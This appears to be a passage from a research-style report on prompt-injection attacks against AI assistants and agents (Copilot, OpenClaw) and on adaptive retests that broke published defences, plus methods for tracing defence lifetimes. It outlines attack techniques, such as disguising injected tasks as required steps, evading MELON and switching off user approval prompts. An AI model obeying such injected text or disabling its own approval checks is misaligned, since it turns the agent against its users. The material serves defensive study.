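The Next Web goes further, reporting "three disclosures in six months", each bypassing the protections of the previous fix. The three are EchoLeak, SearchLeak and Reprompt, a similar one-click attack that Varonis reported in August 2025 and Microsoft patched in January 2026. But EchoLeak and SearchLeak became public a year apart, and Reprompt affected the personal version of Copilot, so it is poor evidence about whether a fix to the business version worked.

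Varonis advised companies to watch for suspicious Copilot search links and to reduce the amount of data that Copilot can index. Indexing less data would not prevent an attack, but it would limit what an attacker could steal, whatever method they used.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can clear a user's inbox, send emails, manage a calendar and check in for flights, according to MITRE (2026). The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025, and it became very popular in late January 2026. According to Beardslee's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), its name changed twice within four days, from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw, so a search for one name can miss reports that use the others.

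Its design gave attackers a lot to work with. It could run any command on the user's computer, stored passwords without encrypting them, and accepted add-ons that nobody had vetted. MITRE (2026) investigated four cases from a period of ten days:

- 25 January: a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. He or she could read passwords for connected services and take full control of the isolated environment, or container, in which the agent ran.
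- 26 January: researchers published an add-on with a malicious prompt hidden inside it, which could run code on the user's computer.
- 1 February: a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the whole computer. This flaw is CVE-2026-25253.
- 3 February: researchers at HiddenLayer, a security company, used instructions on a web page to take lasting control of an agent and send it new commands from a remote server.

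The open control panels were an ordinary security lapse of the kind that Grosse and colleagues often found behind attacks on AI. The HiddenLayer attack used the same method as the 2023 Bing Chat demonstration, in which a page prepared by Greshake's group could turn the chatbot against its user while the page was open. The consequences of the HiddenLayer attack were much worse because its page could make an agent run commands, and its instructions stayed in place for later sessions.

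MITRE traces part of this problem to OpenClaw's memory, which stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, without recording which to trust. Tay had a related weakness but could only post tweets, while OpenClaw could delete files or send data out without asking for approval.

MITRE published its report on 9 February, 15 days after the earliest of the four cases, whereas Tay's case study took four and a half years to appear. The quick publication may explain some loose wording. MITRE calls the cases "critical incidents", and Sundar writes that the team identified techniques that "adversaries rely on", but researchers carried out all four attacks. MITRE also describes seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, although it reports that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere. The seven are probably new to the ATLAS catalogue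 but not to attackers.

### Permissions and approval for agents

Most of the countermeasures that MITRE recommends would limit the damage even if the model followed an attacker's instructions. For example, an agent should have only the permissions it needs and should not use its tools in response to untrusted text, and a person should approve risky actions. MITRE also suggests protecting the agent's memory and separating the component that reads outside text from the one that can act.

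MITRE lists the countermeasures as "still under investigation" for three techniques: getting a user to open a malicious link, changing the agent's configuration, and escaping from the container to the computer itself. The one-click attack of 1 February combined all three. The attacker could change OpenClaw's settings so that it no longer asked the user to confirm anything, which showed that human approval does not protect the user if the agent can switch it off.

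MITRE's report does not cover what OpenClaw's developers changed, but according to the security blogger jcmunera, they released version 2026.2.12 on 13 February with fixes for more than 40 vulnerabilities. They also set up a formal process for reporting flaws, promised to respond to complete reports within 48 hours, and hired a researcher who had publicly broken the product. Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer at once, but people who run their own copies of OpenClaw are protected only after they install the update.

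OpenClaw is also the only one of the three later cases with a published claim of widespread criminal use. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) reports that several groups began exploiting it within 72 hours of its rise in popularity. Cheek works for the security company Flare, which has a commercial interest in such findings, so the claim needs independent confirmation. He published the report on 19 February, six days after the update. To judge whether the update worked, researchers would need to know how many of the compromised computers had installed it before they were attacked.

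## Language-model defences tested again

Outsiders can seldom retest a repaired product such as Copilot, but many developers of language-model defences publish their methods, so other researchers can attack those defences again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences and got past all of them, most with success rates above 90%. For most of the twelve, the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

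The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had earlier helped break defences for image classifiers.

### Four ways of searching for an attack

Nasr and colleagues chose defences that covered a wide range of techniques and used whichever attacks they expected to work best against each, so their results are not a failure rate for the whole field. All the attacks repeat the same loop: propose a text, try it on the defended system, score the result, and use the score to write a better text. They differ in who or what proposes the text.

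- **Gradients:** the attacker uses the model's weights to calculate which pieces of text to swap.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacking model writes texts, and training shifts it towards the kinds that scored well.
- **Search:** a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- **People:** more than 500 participants entered a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

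Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent works with tools such as email and a calendar. The attacker plants text in what the tools return. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

### Defences that rely on prompts or training

Prompting defences add words or markers to what the model reads. Spotlighting, which Microsoft introduced in 2024, marks which text comes from outside sources. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses gradients to find a passage that makes the model refuse known attacks.

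Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences, while adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's task required, so reminding the model of the user's task did not help. Against RPO, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%.

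The 1% and 95% figures both depend on the model. The 1% is for Spotlighting on a model that other developers had already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, even the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defence did very little there. On GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search succeeded in 47% of cases against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have raised these rates, but they did not test this.

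Other developers train the model itself. StruQ separates the prompt into one part for instructions and one for data, and teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data. MetaSecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that disregard injected instructions. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, trains a model to disrupt the internal activity behind a harmful answer before the answer is complete.

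Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to defeat StruQ in every case they tried and Circuit Breakers in 100% of the HarmBench cases. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but adaptive search raised the rate to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early work on images, where training on a fixed set of altered pictures gave little protection against new ones.

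### Filters and hidden checks

A filter is a separate model that reads incoming text or outgoing answers and blocks whatever it classifies as unsafe. It is easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a commercial product whose design is not public.

The search attack received each filter's verdict and confidence score, the same kind of help that Proofpoint's exposed spam scores provided. This is a generous assumption about what an attacker would know. Many of the texts that got through looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a stricter filter would catch more of them but would also block more real notes.

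Data Sentinel is one of the defences that rely on a secret. It prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the text contains an instruction that distracts the model, the model fails to repeat the key and the system raises an alarm. An attack succeeded by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it, so the model still repeated the key.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text rather than the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without information about MELON. With information about how MELON worked, the attack used instructions that applied only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

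The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show what each defence cost and how much it slowed the attacker:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive search success | Median queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
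| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Only MELON and PIGuard looked strong in the static test on this model. PIGuard also resisted adaptive search best, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

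### What the contest measured

Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge in the contest. But the published success rate for a few challenges is 0.0%, which is consistent with that claim only if successes were rare enough to round to zero.

The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence, because participants differed in skill and effort, and each defence was tested on only one pair of user and attacker tasks. MELON reduced the share from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so attackers apparently had to work much harder. With Spotlighting, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this does not prove that Spotlighting helps attackers.

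The researchers could compare people with automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them reached 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

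### Had testing fallen behind?

Nasr and colleagues argue that adaptive testing of language-model defences is "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade ago. They object that developers either replay lists of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack on a small budget without adapting it to the defence.

The comparison with a decade ago is too harsh. Adaptive tests of image defences became standard only by about 2020, so language-model researchers in 2025 had fallen behind the practice of 2020, but hardly behind that of 2015. Nasr and colleagues also support the claim with examples rather than a count of papers. At least one example supports the claim only partly, because Data Sentinel's developers had tested their defence against adaptive attacks, though weaker ones.

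*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier retest by Zhan and colleagues, who attacked eight defences against indirect prompt injection and got past each of them more than half the time.

Some developers have since tested their own defences harder. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains an attacker directly on each defended model. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported in *TriShieldRAG* that their own defence failed.

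TriShieldRAG is a defence for systems that look up documents before answering. It screens documents on arrival, ranks the retrieved ones by trustworthiness, and compares the answers of three different language models. Against old attacks, it cut the success rate of planted false documents from 79% to 1%. Mohanty and colleagues then changed only the documents' formatting, and all 500 they tested passed the first check. The attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a system with no defence. The three models could not correct one another because they all read the same false documents. Their agreement score reached 0.96 out of 1 in conditions where the attack almost always succeeded.

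### Why automated search is harder on text

Attacks on images follow the slope of the network's loss in small steps. Text does not allow such steps because a model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can swap one token for another but cannot move partway towards it. A single swap may also change the model's behaviour completely or not at all.

Adversarial text is hard to find mainly because the gradient, a reliable guide for images, is a poor one for text. GCG, a well-known gradient attack on language models, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise 20 tokens. The number of possibilities is a smaller problem. If a model knows 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, far fewer than the permitted versions of one small photograph.

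Attempts are also harder to score. An attacker altering an image can use the classifier's confidence to tell whether the image is getting closer to the wrong label. An agent either sends the stolen file or does not, so after a hundred failures the attacker may have no idea which attempt came closest. Nasr and colleagues dealt with this by having another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. These ratings can be misleading, as when the model attacking StruQ learned to earn high scores by repeating the target word many times, which revealed little about the defence.

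An automated attack can fail against a weak defence if it has no useful score to guide it. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training defence against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack whose score stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence, so the attack had nothing to improve on. The paper concludes that this failure is not evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

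### How much computing power should the attacker have?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They take this standard from cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would need more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that an attacker can break in a day on rented processors does not provide comparable security.

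This is a sensible way to test whether a defence is robust, but it leaves out some of the protection around a deployed product. An operator can limit attempts, close suspicious accounts and look for repeated failures. A defence that makes an attack cost more than it earns may be worth having even if a richer attacker could beat it.

However, an attacker can often practise on their own account and use the finished text on the victim only once. Someone who finds a working jailbreak can also publish it for others to copy. A limit on attempts slows these attackers but may not stop them.

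The choice of standard matters less for the 2025 results than it might seem, because the attacks needed few queries. The median number of queries in a successful search ranged from 13 to 110 across the models and defences on AgentDojo. A limit of 50 queries a day, which Microsoft once placed on Bing Chat, would have delayed the typical attack by two days at most.

### Limiting what injected text can do

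Some designs, like Microsoft's later measures for Copilot, limit the damage once an attacker has fooled the model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks the source of each piece of data, and checks the data against fixed rules before each action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Anna the meeting notes. The plan has two steps, finding the notes and emailing them to Anna. An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a third step, such as deleting the calendar, because the plan already exists. An attacker might still change Anna's address if the agent has to take it from the notes. But the software records that the address came from an untrusted document, so a rule can block the email or require the user's approval.

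*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results that CaMeL's developers reported. Under attack on AgentDojo, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection succeeded within the developers' threat model.

That threat model excludes some important attacks. CaMeL does not prevent a planted document from causing a misleading summary, because no forbidden action takes place. Its developers also demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways for data to leak. In one, an attacker triggers an error, and the error itself reveals information.

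Some useful tasks also conflict with the design. If a user asks an agent to read an email and do whatever it requests, the outside text has to influence the plan. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but people who see many requests may start approving them without reading them.

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL. They explain that their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks because a CaMeL agent makes its plan before it sees the injected text. They add that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. The explanation is reasonable, but five of the researchers had helped to develop CaMeL, so a test by outsiders would be valuable.

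Narisetty and colleagues ran a small outside test of a related defence, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. They used a weak language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups:

| Condition | Attack success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
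| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack tried to get the model that writes Progent's permissions to allow the harmful action. It did worse than the standard attack, probably because its milder wording was less effective on the agent. The low figure may therefore be due more to the weakness of the attack than to Progent. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and their results have not been peer-reviewed. The defended agent was also much less useful and needed about 15 times as many language-model calls per task.

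Ordinary code can also check what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When the application's own code checked the model's answers, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, searching an answer for a known secret is much easier for a program than recognising a harmful email or payment.

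Companies often combine these approaches. Microsoft uses Spotlighting as one of several layers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, and has developed FIDES, which tracks the flow of information through an agent to block injections by fixed rules.

### RETA and training on varied attacks

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make training work against adaptive attackers. They argue that earlier defences failed because they checked whether a text looked like an injection, and an attacker can always reword the text. Their method, RETA, therefore trains the agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which an attacker cannot change.

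Training has two stages. First, an attacking model learns to hijack an undefended agent. It earns points for success and extra points for a strategy unlike those already on record, to discourage variations on one trick. The agent then trains on the successful attacks, earning points for refusing the attacker's task, completing the user's task, and explaining its next action in terms of what the user asked.

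He and colleagues tested RETA with six adaptive attacks on two small models. The attacks' average success rate was 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B, and no attack exceeded 7.5%.

These figures rest on only 40 test cases per model. Each case was tried with six attacks, so 2.92% is seven successful attacks out of 240 and 3.75% is nine. On the Llama model, MetaSecAlign allowed 12, three more than RETA. The difference was clearer on Qwen3-4B, where RETA allowed seven and MetaSecAlign allowed 30, but the agent completed 55.8% of user tasks under attack with RETA and 69.2% with MetaSecAlign.

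The attacks may also have been weak. He and colleagues chose cases in which the undefended models were already vulnerable, yet the adaptive attacks succeeded on average in only 32.1% of tries against undefended Qwen3-4B and 14.2% against undefended Llama-3.1-8B. With MetaSecAlign, those rates fell to 12.5% and 5%, whereas the attacks by Nasr and colleagues had succeeded 96% of the time against a larger model trained with MetaSecAlign. The figures are not directly comparable because the models differ, but the gap is a reason to test RETA against stronger attacks before trusting it.

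RETA also differs from the adversarial training that held up for images, because its attacking model practises on the undefended agent. The agent therefore never trains on attacks designed to beat its improved version. In the remaining failures, He and colleagues also found that the agent's reasoning sometimes identified an injected instruction, but the agent carried it out anyway.

### Prompt-injection results in system cards

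Developers of commercial models publish some results in system cards, documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. In these results, an attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack from the security firm Gray Swan got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts, and 63% within a hundred.

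If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For *p* = 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured 63% is much lower than 99%, which suggests that some test cases were easy to attack and others resisted repeated attempts, a difference that a single average does not show.

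The setting matters as much. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The newer model appears more vulnerable than the older one in coding environments, but Anthropic may have used a stronger attack.

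Comparisons are safer within one test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these success rates within 15 attempts on the same benchmark:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

A single attempt hijacked Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time, but an attacker can place one text where many agents will read it. If 10,000 agents read the text and the same rate applied, it would hijack about 20 of them.

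Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The figure also comes from Anthropic, which sells the model.

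### A stronger automated attacker

Google DeepMind published a harder test in November 2026, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It used 16 AI agents that worked in teams, shared notes and copied one another's best attempts. The agents had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios to make the target use a tool unrelated to its task, for instance to record somebody's blood pressure while it was booking a tutoring session.

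Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, resisted in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Three earlier Gemini models and three models with public weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash) resisted in one to ten. Kurakin and colleagues did not test Claude, so their results do not contradict those for Claude Opus 5.

The attacker's tasks were harmless, and a model might refuse harmful ones delivered the same way. Google also switched off the defences that normally surround its Gemini models. In a separate test with those defences on, a version of the attack with a budget of only 25 queries succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

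Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks by people are close to saturation, because fewer than 1% of the attacks from a public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people wrote those attacks against other models, so replaying them is a static test. It does not show that people would fail if they could adapt their attacks to the new models.

Gemini 4 Argon's results in Google's tests depended heavily on the strength of the automated attacker and the number of attempts it was allowed. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts. When another copy of Argon ran the attack, Argon resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 by the end of the full budget.

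## How to reconstruct the history of a defence from incomplete records

Google's test of Gemini 4 Argon measured one model's resistance at one point in time. To trace a defence over time, a historian has to combine several results from different records. The gaps between these records make it hard to work out what share of defences fail, how long defences last and how many attacks went unrecorded.

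### Fixing the threat model and collecting records

The historian should first write down the threat model the developer claimed to cover. Otherwise an attack outside that threat model may look like a failure of the defence.

Describing what the attacker knew is safer than copying a label such as "white-box". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found papers that used these labels inconsistently. The "white-box" attacker knew the training data in one paper but not in another. One "black-box" attacker had no data to build a substitute model, while another already had trained models for the same task.

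The next step is to search several kinds of record, because each leaves out something different. *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (Tuovinen and Halunen, 2024) reports a November 2023 search of six public databases for confirmed events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and did demonstrable harm. Only six cases met all four conditions, and two general databases of cybersecurity cases contributed none. One of the six, the malicious PyTorch package, hardly fits, since it did not deceive a model.

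Anyone tracing a defence needs research papers, developers' statements, release notes and vulnerability lists as well as incident records. A log of the search terms and dates is useful because it helps show what a search could have missed. Tuovinen and Halunen searched two incident databases for words such as "adversarial", "breach" and "hack". Their search would miss a news story that described a trick in everyday language.

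### Merging duplicates and dating events

Duplicate papers are fairly easy to find. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, converted titles to lower case, removed punctuation and extra spaces, and counted identical titles once. This method would miss a paper whose title changed between the preprint and the conference version.

Duplicate incidents can be hard to spot. Tuovinen and Halunen found one case in AVID twice, once as a vulnerability and once as a report. The OECD's monitor groups news in a four-day window, so a late article about an old event can create a new entry, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). But the AI Incident Database sometimes puts several related events under one title.

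Two events can also involve the same technique under different names. OECD's *Conversation Overflow Attacks Exploit AI Email Security to Enable Phishing* (2024) describes phishing emails that contain hidden harmless text to mislead AI filters. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes what appears to be the same technique. A historian should record two events but one technique, which closely resembles the good-word attack of the early 2000s.

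Each event needs more than one date. For an attack, these are the dates when someone discovered it, reported it to the developer, published it and first used it to do harm. For a defence, they are the dates when the developer announced it and when it reached users. Comparing different kinds of date can make events appear in the wrong order. Microsoft deployed its fix for EchoLeak in May 2025 and the public learned of the flaw in June, so a timeline that dates attacks by public disclosure and defences by deployment would put the fix before the attack. Likewise, Athalye and colleagues published their attacks on defences from a conference before the conference took place, so a timeline that dates those defences by the conference would show them broken before they were introduced.

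If the exact date is unknown, it is better to record the earliest and latest possible dates than to guess.

### Linking events and grading the evidence

A change that followed an attack may have had another cause. Four grades are enough to show how well the records support a link:

| Grade | Evidence that the attack led to the change |
|---|---|
| Strong | The developer named the attack as the reason at the time, and documents or tests confirm that the change addressed it |
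| Moderate | The developer named the attack but gave no details that outsiders could check |
| Weak | The change came soon afterwards and would have hindered the attack, but nobody stated the reason |
| None | Only the order of events suggests a link |

Cylance's 2019 changes deserve the top grade because the company described them as a response to the bypass and a laboratory tested the result. Microsoft's decision to stop Bing Chat from reading GitHub Pages deserves a lower grade, because the evidence for a link is the timing and the fact that the block disabled the demonstration. The five-turn limit on Bing Chat conversations should not be linked to an attack, since Microsoft gave a different reason for it.

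Evidence on whether the defence then reduced attacks needs a separate grade. That grade should be high for a before-and-after test with an adaptive attack and low for a fall in reported attacks alone, such as the decline of image spam.

### A record form for one defence

The form below covers a detector that Carlini and Wagner retested in 2017. Grosse and others developed it by training a classifier to give altered images a separate label.

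| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker makes small changes to an image of a handwritten digit |
| Published | Within about a year before the retest |
| Result against older attacks | Nearly 100% detection of images from two earlier methods |
| Retested | Presented on 3 November 2017 |
| Version tested | Rebuilt by the testers |
| Attacker's knowledge in the retest | Everything, including the trained network |
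| Result | The attack always succeeded, and the average change to the image grew from 2.05 to 2.26 (L2 distance) |
| Result outside the claim | On colour photographs, catching 70% of altered images meant rejecting 40% of unaltered ones |
| Lifetime | About a year at most |
| Evidence that the attack defeated the defence | Strong, because the testers attacked the network with and without it |
| Developer's response | Unknown |

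The result on colour photographs has its own row because the developers had not claimed that the detector worked on them. The result is useful to anyone considering the method, but it does not contradict the developers' claims.

The last field is empty because Carlini and Wagner's paper establishes that the detector failed, but not whether its developers repaired it. A historian would have to search the developers' later papers to find out. Carlini and Wagner also beat a very similar detector by another group in almost the same way. The two failures should have separate forms, but they are poor evidence of two separate weaknesses.

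### Why 42 out of 44 is not a failure rate

With many such forms, it is tempting to add up the results. Four re-evaluation studies provide an easy total:

| Study | Broken | How the researchers chose the defences | Example of a defence counted as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 of 10 | All the methods in the first seven papers on detectors | A detector that still forced much larger changes to the image |
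| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 7 of 9 | All the unproven white-box defences at one conference | A defence that kept 55% accuracy |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 of 13 | A selection to illustrate different ideas | A defence that kept 37% accuracy |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 of 12 | A selection covering a wide range of techniques | A filter that stopped 29% of attacks on one model |

Together the researchers broke 42 of 44 defences, or 95%. The 44 are not a random sample of all published defences. If they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 99%, but that interval does not account for how the researchers chose them.

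If 100 defences existed and half were sound, experienced attackers could pick 44 that looked weak, break 42 and report the same 95%, although only 50% of all the defences were weak. There is no evidence that the real selections were this lopsided, but the total alone is not enough to rule it out. Two studies, by Carlini and Wagner and by Athalye and colleagues, tested whole categories and broke 17 of 19 defences between them (89%). That figure is easier to interpret but applies only to certain image defences from 2017 and 2018.

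The threat models also differ. An attacker who is allowed to change each colour value by up to 8 has little in common with one who can rewrite an email hundreds of times and see a filter's score after each attempt. The 95% is therefore not the chance that any particular attacker will succeed.

"Broken" also has several meanings. Carlini and Wagner found that five of the ten detectors they tested added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The total counts all ten as broken. Athalye and colleagues counted six complete breaks and one partial break. If only complete breaks counted, their result would be 6 of 9, and the other studies would need recounting by the same rule.

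The four studies are also not independent, since Nicholas Carlini worked on all of them. The results may partly reflect the unusual skill of a small group of attackers. They are still a good reason to distrust a defence that only its developers have tested, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely its own defence is to fail.

### Measuring how long defences last

A defence's lifetime could run from its publication to the first published attack that breaks it within its stated threat model. Some defences have not been broken yet, and either leaving them out or treating today as the end of their lifetimes would make defences look shorter-lived than they are.

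Medical researchers face this problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. They call those cases censored, meaning that the patient survived for at least the recorded time. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, whose formula appears in *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026):

*S*(*t*) = Π (1 − *d*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ), multiplied over every time *t*ⱼ up to *t* at which something broke

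Here *S*(*t*) is the estimated share of defences that last longer than *t*, *d*ⱼ is the number of defences that broke at time *t*ⱼ, and *n*ⱼ is the number still unbroken and under observation just before *t*ⱼ.

In a made-up example of eight defences, attackers broke four, after 4, 8, 8 and 20 months. The other four were unbroken when observation ended, after 6, 15, 24 and 30 months.

| Month | Unbroken and observed just before | Broken | Estimated share that lasts longer |
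|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 88% × 4/6 = 58% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 58% × 2/3 = 39% |

Only six defences remain in the second row because one broke at month 4 and observation of another ended at month 6. The estimate first falls below 50% at month 20, so 20 months is the median lifetime. The average for the four broken defences alone is only 10 months.

For AI defences the hard part is deciding what "under observation" means. A patient's death usually gets noticed, but a weak defence can stay unbroken for years because nobody attacks it. Suppose that no outsider ever tested the two invented defences that lasted 24 and 30 months. If the historian removes them, the estimate for month 20 drops from 39% to zero:

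(5/6) × (2/4) × (0/1) = 0

The data on broken defences are the same in both calculations. The whole difference comes from two defences about which nobody learned anything.

A better rule is to end observation at the last serious independent test. A defence that survived an adaptive attack at month 12 would count as unbroken for 12 months, even if it is now three years old. This rule has its own bias, because researchers who attack a defence and fail may never publish the attempt. A sensible analysis would report the curve both with and without the untested defences.

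Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, applied the method to cryptography, where people have been trying to break published systems for much longer. Their data set has 22 generations of the mathematical assumptions behind cryptographic systems. Ten had been broken, after 6 to 22 years. They estimated that about 45% survive beyond 22 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 77%, so the estimate is very uncertain even for a well-studied field.

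Gupta and Rana also found that breaks cluster, because one new technique can defeat several systems. Breaks of AI defences cluster even more. All 42 breaks in the pooled total come from four papers, so treating them as 42 independent failures would make a survival curve look far more precise than it is. The dates of the breaks would also depend on when those researchers did the work. A defence published a month before a large retest would have a short recorded lifetime, while an equally weak one published a month after it might go unbroken for years.

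### Estimating how many attacks the catalogues miss

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two overlapping catalogues of attacks can serve in the same way. If catalogue A has *n*₁ cases, catalogue B has *n*₂, and *m* cases appear in both, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The reasoning is that B contains a share *m*/*n*₁ of A's cases, so it probably contains the same share of all cases. If A has 60 cases, B has 40 and 30 are in both, *N* is 60 × 40 / 30, or 80. Together the catalogues contain 70 different cases, so about ten are missing.

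The formula assumes that being in one catalogue doesn't make a case more likely to be in the other. Incident databases violate this assumption because they draw on the same news. Suppose there were 200 attacks and the press reported 80 of them. If A and B each chose independently from those 80 stories, they would overlap by about 30 cases, and the formula would again give 80, which is the number of attacks reported in the press and excludes the other 120.

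Unequal publicity makes this worse. Incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Famous cases are likely to appear in both catalogues, which increases *m* and lowers the estimate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also suggests that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database is growing, because individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

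Failing to match records of the same case raises the estimate instead. If the historian recognised only 20 of the 30 shared cases, *N* would rise from 80 to 120.

Published sizes alone are not enough to try this on the real databases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 905 incidents in AIAAIC and 657 in the AI Incident Database on 5 May 2024, but did not count how many appeared in both. Tuovinen and Halunen, who consulted AIAAIC that March, gave its size as about 1,400, apparently because they included other kinds of entry. The two databases also define their subject differently, so a controversy that qualifies for AIAAIC may have no chance of entering the AI Incident Database.

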